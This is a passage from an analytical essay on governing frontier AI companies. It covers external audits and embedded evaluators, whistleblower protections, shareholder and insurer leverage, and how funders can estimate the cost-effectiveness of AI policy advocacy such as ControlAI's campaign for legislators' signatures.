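| White House accord | Each company | Each company | A committee of the company's board |

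None of the three AI arrangements passes. METR refuses fees, which removes one temptation, but the companies still decide whom to invite and what to do about the findings. Amodei's June 2026 proposal does better on what happens after the findings because it would let a government agency block or withdraw a dangerous model, The Decoder reports.

Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly requirement would stop a company from ending the audits after an embarrassing one. But if developers still hire the auditors and negotiate the fee, Illinois will have copied Gujarat's old system. The registry that California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed in 2025 would enrol AI auditors with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. A registry can help the state exclude dishonest auditors, but the state is unlikely to find them without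 repeat checks.

The two ideas would work better together. A state could charge large developers a levy, use it to pay auditors, and choose the auditors at random from the registry. Random selection would achieve little at first, because frontier AI has only a handful of capable evaluators, compared with dozens of audit firms in Gujarat, and several already work with the companies. Until there are more, the state could assign evaluators in rotation and bar them from working for a company they have recently audited.

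### The companies' objections

**Trade secrets.** Evaluators often need information that would help a competitor, such as how a company trains its models. CNA reports that companies fear visiting staff could take it to rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, as a precaution, binding agreements cover the METR team, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

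Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argues that publishing what speeds up Anthropic's research would show others how to go faster and so increase the danger METR had warned about. This is a better argument for redactions, but it only justifies keeping some evidence from the public. A second evaluator or a government testing body could still read the full report and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

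**Security.** Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near misses. Keeping the evidence on the company's machines avoids most of this risk. In the July trial, the evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building.

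Sacks's objection that small companies can't afford audits is a reason to exempt small companies, but not frontier companies. METR's inquiry involved $400,000 of model use, which is about 0.0005% of what Anthropic raised in November.

For outside audits, skilled people are scarcer than money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. Until the AI audit teams grow, each should check a few claims properly and say which ones it did not check.

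### Employees who report, sign or resign

Employees see things that auditors don't think to ask about. But ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, if they report a catastrophic danger to a manager with the power to act, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team may not be protected, and the law doesn't cover leaks to newspapers. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover more people, but Congress hasn't passed it.

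It will be hard to tell how well such laws work, because a successful internal report may leave no public trace. The clearest change at a frontier company began in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares. Vox then reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such promises, and within about a week the company released most former employees from them.

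Letters from staff have had mixed results. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned, and he was reinstated within days. Both groups asked their own employer for something it could do immediately, and Microsoft had offered jobs to the OpenAI staff.

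*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that 1,171 employees signed in July 2026, asked the US government rather than the signatories' employers to act, and it carried no threat. Congress has not passed a law in response. Two months after the letter, the heads of the largest companies endorsed a slower pace. The letter may have made that easier by showing how many of their own staff agreed, but the Hugging Face attack became public in the same month and probably mattered more. A follow-up letter should name one measure that the signatories' employers could adopt by a fixed date, such as giving evaluators the right to publish what staff tell them.

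Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention, especially in Congress. Four days later, Amodei published his essay and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The resignation may have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to explain the commitment, because Anthropic had started giving METR sensitive data earlier in the year.

Someone who resigns can speak freely, and listeners take the warning more seriously because of what the person gave up. But a person can resign only once, their knowledge of the company soon goes out of date, and their replacement may be less worried about the risks. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the long-term safety team they had led. Evan Hubinger publicly shares Coxon's fear of extinction and still leads a team at Anthropic, but not every company would tolerate an employee who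 voiced that fear in public.

Staying makes sense for a researcher who can name a decision they could change in the next six months. Leaving makes more sense when the company wants them to vouch for something false, or when they have specific evidence that can't become known any other way. Either way, the first step is to see an independent lawyer before copying any documents. The second is to raise the concern internally in writing, so that the company can't later claim it didn't know.

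### Investors

Shareholders in a listed American company can propose a resolution for the annual meeting. At Apple's meeting in February 2024, 37.5% of votes backed a request from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, for a report on how the company uses AI. That was a high share for a proposal the board opposed, but such resolutions rarely bind a company even when they pass. At Meta and Alphabet the founders hold a majority of the votes, so outside shareholders can't pass a resolution without their support.

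Anthropic's listing in November gives investors a new but slow way to influence the company, through shareholder resolutions. Under thresholds that the Securities and Exchange Commission set in 2020, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year before proposing one. If those thresholds still apply, people who bought at the listing can't file until November 2027. They can sue sooner if the company misleads them about a serious risk, and it may have to compensate them. A published finding that contradicts the company's own account could therefore become expensive for it.

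Investors have more power while a company still needs their money, and at least once they have used it to change a frontier company's structure. In 2025 SoftBank planned to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but reserved the right to cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank's condition was meant to protect its return and had nothing to do with safety. An investor could make an independent audit a condition in the same way, but if others are competing to invest, the company can take their money instead. No shareholder vote or investor condition is publicly known to have delayed a dangerous model.

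### Insurers

Insurers have so far mostly avoided covering AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which must then bear any losses themselves or ask the developer to cover them. A few specialists do offer AI cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, tests AI agents against a safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

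The sums insured are too small to matter to a frontier developer. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. An insurer that covers the first $300 million expects to pay $300,000 a year, and a premium based on that figure gives the developer almost no reason to slow down.

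Congress dealt with a similar gap for nuclear power by making reactor operators share a pool, now worth about $16 billion, that pays for an accident at any of their plants. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. A pool for frontier AI could give developers the same incentive and charge more to those with worse records, but it would need trustworthy audits to identify them.

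## Measuring results and comparing actions by cost

Because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen, a foundation that pays for briefings or audits can't check its estimates the way an insurer can check them against past claims. It has to judge its grants by intermediate outcomes, the measurable results on the way to the final effect, and decide how much evidence each one provides.

### From meetings to lower risk

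ControlAI's British campaign shows how the evidence thins out between the first activity and the final effect.

| Rung | ControlAI's record in Britain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 160 by May 2026 | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Signatures | 125 legislators | Whether they would have signed anyway, and what they will do next |
| Bills | An amendment on emergency shutdown and a bill to ban superintelligence | Whether Parliament would pass either |
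| Laws | None | Whether officials would enforce one |
| Company conduct | No known change | Whether a change would make AI safer |
| Risk | Nobody can observe it | How likely a catastrophe was to begin with |

The lower rungs are easy to count because the organisation controls them, and a team that wants more meetings can usually arrange them. Results higher up matter more, but many other people contribute to them, so it is harder to say who deserves credit.

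Many messages can yield few signatures. Andrea Miotti reports that people used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to British and American legislators. According to lgonza, over 10,000 of these were emails from British subscribers, and these emails alone persuaded an estimated five to ten legislators to sign. By that estimate, each signature took at least 1,000 emails.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

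The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. When no experiment is possible, an evaluator can trace who changed what and when, ask decision-makers what influenced them, check predictions made beforehand, or compare the action with similar ones.

Tracing works best when it follows something specific, such as a clause that appears first in a campaigner's memo and later in a bill. ControlAI drafted Alex Sobel's bill, so it clearly influenced the text, but tracing can't show whether Sobel would have found another draft without ControlAI. Tracing misleads when the evaluator starts from the campaigner's own account and looks only for signs of influence.

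Market prices sometimes allow a more elaborate estimate. In 2009 the US House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, but it failed in the Senate. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that traders were betting on the bill's passage, so researchers could see which companies' shares rose or fell as its chances improved. They compared these expected gains and losses with what each company spent on lobbying, then used a model of competing lobbyists to estimate the bill's chances without any lobbying. University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* estimates that more than $700 million of lobbying, for and against, cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. That estimate depends on the accuracy of both the model and the traders' judgement.

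Asking the decision maker is cheaper. But legislators like to think they reached their own conclusions, and some will flatter a visitor by overstating the visitor's influence. Even an honest person may not know what they would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes an organisation that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for charities. A survey suggested that 15% of the money came from donors who had already come across the idea of effective giving. The funder therefore counted only the other 85%, or $2.27 for each dollar spent. That deduction is probably too small, because some of the remaining donors might have come across the idea a year later.

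Recording predictions stops people from claiming afterwards that they expected a success all along. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, reports that Open Philanthropy reviewed about 1,000 of its staff's predictions and found them slightly optimistic. Events that staff gave a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. But measuring a grant's effect takes two forecasts, one with the grant and one without, and only one can be checked. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting which bills pass and still be wrong about how much a grant helped. Asking outsiders for the forecast without the grant could help, since they have no reason to make it too pessimistic.

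### ControlAI beside eight other campaigns

Lgonza's post compares ControlAI with similar campaigns and concludes that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for anyone who takes extinction from superintelligence seriously. Its two authors are hardly neutral, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded.

Two of the eight campaigns recruited other kinds of people. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors and Greenpeace signed up voters. The table recalculates the rates for the remaining six from the figures in the post. A staff-year is one person working full-time for a year, and the ranges come from the post's uncertainty about staff numbers.

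| Campaign | What legislators did | Number | Period | Per year | Per parliamentary staff-year | Per staff-year, all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 | 6–10 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 | 3 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 | 15–22 |
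| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 | About 1 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 | No staff |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 | Under 1 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 | Under 1 |

ControlAI recruited supporters about twice as fast as Zero Hour, the most similar campaign, and only the Big Ask was faster. ControlAI's lead in efficiency is less certain. Zero Hour gained 22 supporters per staff-year if it had two people working on Parliament, or 45 if it had one, compared with ControlAI's 31. Counting all staff puts the People's Pledge first, but this understates ControlAI's efficiency because some of its employees worked on the media or other countries. Counting only its three advisers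 overstates it, because colleagues helped them.

The comparison also depends on which legislators are counted. Excluding those from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, ControlAI gained about 70 signatories a year, or 23 per parliamentary staff-year. About 46 of its signatories are MPs, which is roughly 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour's 192 MPs in five and a half years. ControlAI therefore signed up legislators faster than Zero Hour overall, but not MPs, whose votes usually decide whether a bill passes.

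The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask collected signatures on an early day motion, which mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* likens to an internal petition that rarely leads to a debate. Signing ControlAI's statement is probably a bigger commitment than signing an early day motion, but a smaller one than backing a particular bill, as Zero Hour's supporters did.

A reader made a similar point in the comments on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay from ControlAI. The reader counted 35 MPs among the signatories at the time, while 33 had signed a February motion to restrict AI chatbots. The reader then looked up five of the 35, a very small sample, and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. The essay's author replied that experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and that the experts were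 wrong. The signatures refute that warning, but they don't show that the signatories treat the subject as a priority.

Lgonza gives ControlAI credit for working on a new issue. When ControlAI began, the only sitting legislator known to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk was Ted Lieu in the United States. Zero Hour, by contrast, started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The first signatures are harder to get on a new issue, but there are also fewer organised opponents, and most members have not yet taken a side.

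The eight campaigns used for comparison are all well known and fairly successful, so the comparison leaves out campaigns that failed. Recruitment speed is also a poor predictor of what happens later. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

Most importantly, comparing speeds doesn't show how many people would have signed without ControlAI. Lgonza's better argument for ControlAI's effect is that legislators in other countries, the nearest thing to a comparison group, had not spoken about extinction in such numbers. But Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, which may have made its legislators more willing to listen. News can also prompt legislators to speak out quickly, as when dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Jacob Coxon's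 resignation.

### The cost of a signature

Three advisers working for 16 months make four staff-years. If each staff-year cost $150,000, an invented figure, the campaign would have spent $600,000 on its advisers, or $4,800 per signature. Counting all 9 to 15 employees raises the cost per signature to between $14,400 and $24,000. If half of the signatories would have signed anyway, the cost per additional signature is twice as high in each case.

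These figures are averages, but a new grant would pay for additional signatures, which may be harder to win. According to *My cost effectiveness unit*, an essay by someone who advises donors on AI safety, average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times that of additional money. On that estimate, if signatures have cost $4,800 each on average, an additional one could cost between $7,200 and $240,000.

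### Numbers for the foundation's three applicants

Screening the three applicants by their causal chains favoured the audit body if it could show a signed agreement with a frontier company, and the briefing team if it could not. The table compares the applicants numerically, assuming that each would receive $1 million. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Applicant | Assumptions | Chance that the grant averts a catastrophe |
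|---|---|---|
| Briefing team | It raises a law's chance of passing by 0.5 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points | 5 in a million |
| Message laboratory | There is a 20% chance that a campaign uses its findings, which then help the same law as much as the briefings would | 1 in a million |
| Audit body without an agreement | There is a 30% chance of access, then a 20% chance of finding a serious fault, then a 50% chance that someone makes the company repair it, which cuts the risk by 0.01 points | 3 in a million |
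| Audit body with a signed agreement | The same, but access is certain | 10 in a million |

The ranking matches the earlier one, but this doesn't confirm it, because the same judgements lie behind both.

The inputs could easily be very different. Suppose the briefing team raises the law's chance of passing by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, and the law reduces the risk by 0.01 to 1 percentage points. Multiplying the two low values gives a 1 in 10 million chance that the grant averts a catastrophe. Multiplying the two high values gives 1 in 5,000, which is 2,000 times as high. All the other results in the table fall within this range, so the calculation can't show whether the briefing team is better or worse than the audit body.

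The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. *My cost effectiveness unit* gives a formula for combining such ranges when the inputs are independent and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, the 80% range for the result spans a factor of about 240, which is still far too wide for choosing between grants.

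The average also depends mostly on the high guesses, so whoever supplies the optimistic inputs largely determines the answer. Someone who thinks the lowest and highest results are equally likely should expect about 100 in a million, nearly all of it from the optimistic case.

The Waxman–Markey estimate gives a reason to doubt the top of the range. Dividing $700 million by 13 points gives about $54 million a point, so a team that moved a law by two points for $1 million would be doing about 100 times better. That could be possible, because much of the lobbying on that bill cancelled out, but an applicant who claims such an effect should explain why its spending would be so much more effective. Zelizer's experiment in a state legislature, which gained one cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill, can also help estimate the first input, though no experiment can help estimate the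 second.

The calculation is more useful for comparing actions that work in the same way. The briefing team and the message laboratory would both help pass the same law, so its value cancels out. On these assumptions, the team does five times as much good whether the law removes 0.01 points of risk or a full point.

It also shows which facts are worth finding out. The audit body ranks above the briefing team once its chance of getting access exceeds 50%, so the foundation should spend its time checking the agreement with the company rather than refining its estimate of extinction risk.

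Trying different inputs shows how much a surprising result depends on one guess. *My cost effectiveness unit* compares several ways of spending money on AI safety. On its example numbers, some of which are placeholders, an extra $1 million for Alex Bores's congressional campaign scores 75 and extra money for AI safety non-profits scores 1. The 75 is based on the assumption that $1 million raises Bores's chance of winning by six percentage points. If it raised his chance by half a point, the score would fall to about 6.

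The same essay warns that most people are so bad at choosing such numbers that their errors will outweigh any real differences between the options. A commenter points to an experiment in which six researchers and forecasters valued pieces of research by comparing them in pairs. They disagreed widely with each other, and their own answers were inconsistent. The foundation's trustees should therefore write down their inputs separately before discussing them, to see where they disagree.

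The table also omits harm. A briefing team that made AI safety a partisan cause could lower the law's chances, and that effect would have to be entered in the model as a negative number.

### How large funders say they judge policy work

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion that year. For grants in areas such as global health, it uses a formula that Hickman sets out:

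return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

A grant should generally score above 2,000, meaning that each dollar does as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

Much of the work of measuring results is estimating what would have happened without the grant. Hickman explains that staff assume most benefits would have come about eventually, and that by default a grant brings them forward by five years, or less in busy fields. Five years would usually be too generous for AI policy, where another shock might have produced the same law within months.

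Staff also divide credit among the groups that contributed to a result. In an example from Open Philanthropy, a group that campaigned for better treatment of chickens helped win promises affecting 34 million birds at any one time. The funder counted 5.4 million after giving other groups their share and allowing for the work needed to make companies keep their promises. ControlAI's 125 signatures need similar deductions. Without such deductions, three organisations that worked on one bill could each claim full credit for it.

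Even careful estimates change. When Open Philanthropy funded a trial of a cholesterol drug as a tuberculosis treatment, it expected the grant to bring the treatment forward by one year. Just over a year later, staff thought three years was a more accurate estimate, and they would have lowered their estimated chance of success from 40% to 30%. Estimates for AI policy are unlikely to be more stable.

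For AI governance, the same funder relies more on judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, says that staff evaluate applications "holistically". At the first stage they look mainly at whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk and at the applicant's track record and judgement. They consider cost-effectiveness later, mostly by checking that the budget is reasonable. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal depending on results.

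This is sensible given how little we can conclude from the numbers, but it makes the funder's decisions hard for outsiders to check. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to oversee its work on American AI policy. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises the institute's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact". Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of the institute, so it is also praising its own decision. A funder that makes such claims should publish at least one case in detail, including what it thinks would have happened without the grantee.

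Coefficient Giving now also has an app that uses AI to draft a calculation from a grant idea, and a staff member then reviews the draft. This saves time, but it doesn't add any information about how much risk a law would remove.

### Whether to spread the money

Todd argues that no single measure guarantees safety, that many together could greatly improve the odds, and that anyone confident in their own choice is wrong. Uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to spread money widely. A small donor who expects 10 in a million from the audit body and 5 in a million from the briefing team does the most good on average by giving everything to the audit body, even if they are very unsure of both figures.

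Diminishing returns are a better reason to fund several organisations. An organisation may spend its first million dollars on its best staff and its tenth million on work that adds little, so a large funder will soon do more good by funding another one. This matters much less to someone giving $10,000.

Some actions also make others more valuable. Auditors who find a fault need an official with the power to act on it, and a law that creates this power depends on competent auditors. Supporting both can achieve more than spending twice as much on either one alone.

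Finally, a funder learns from the work it supports. A foundation that could afford two applicants might fund the audit body and the briefing team for one year, and hold back a third of its money for whichever did better against predictions written down at the start. Each initial grant should still be large enough for the recipient to hire the people it needs.

### Counting rewards what is countable

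A team that has to report signatures will look for the legislators most likely to sign, and will be tempted to weaken its statement to get more signatures. It will spend less time on a minister's adviser who can't sign anything. Counting signatures can mislead, as Lgonza's own figures show. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings on AI with Britain's science department in about fifteen months, more than all the non-industry groups together. Those meetings produced no signatures, but nobody would call them useless.

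In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that evaluating advocacy is "a form of trained judgment" (quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review) rather than a scientific method. In politics, opponents adapt and accidents matter, so a good campaign can fail and a poor one can succeed. According to the Tamarack Institute's summary, they advise funders to take a long view, support a range of strategies and judge the whole organisation rather than single projects.

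This is persuasive about targets, but it gives funders a lot of freedom to favour people they already like. Their judgement is easier to trust when they have written down beforehand what they expect and what would change their minds. The foundation could ask the briefing team to name the ten legislators whose support would matter most, including some who seem unlikely to give it, and check after a year what those ten have done. The team couldn't improve that result by collecting easier signatures. The team should also be able to report work that prevented something, such as a harmful clause that a committee dropped, with the drafts and emails that show its part.
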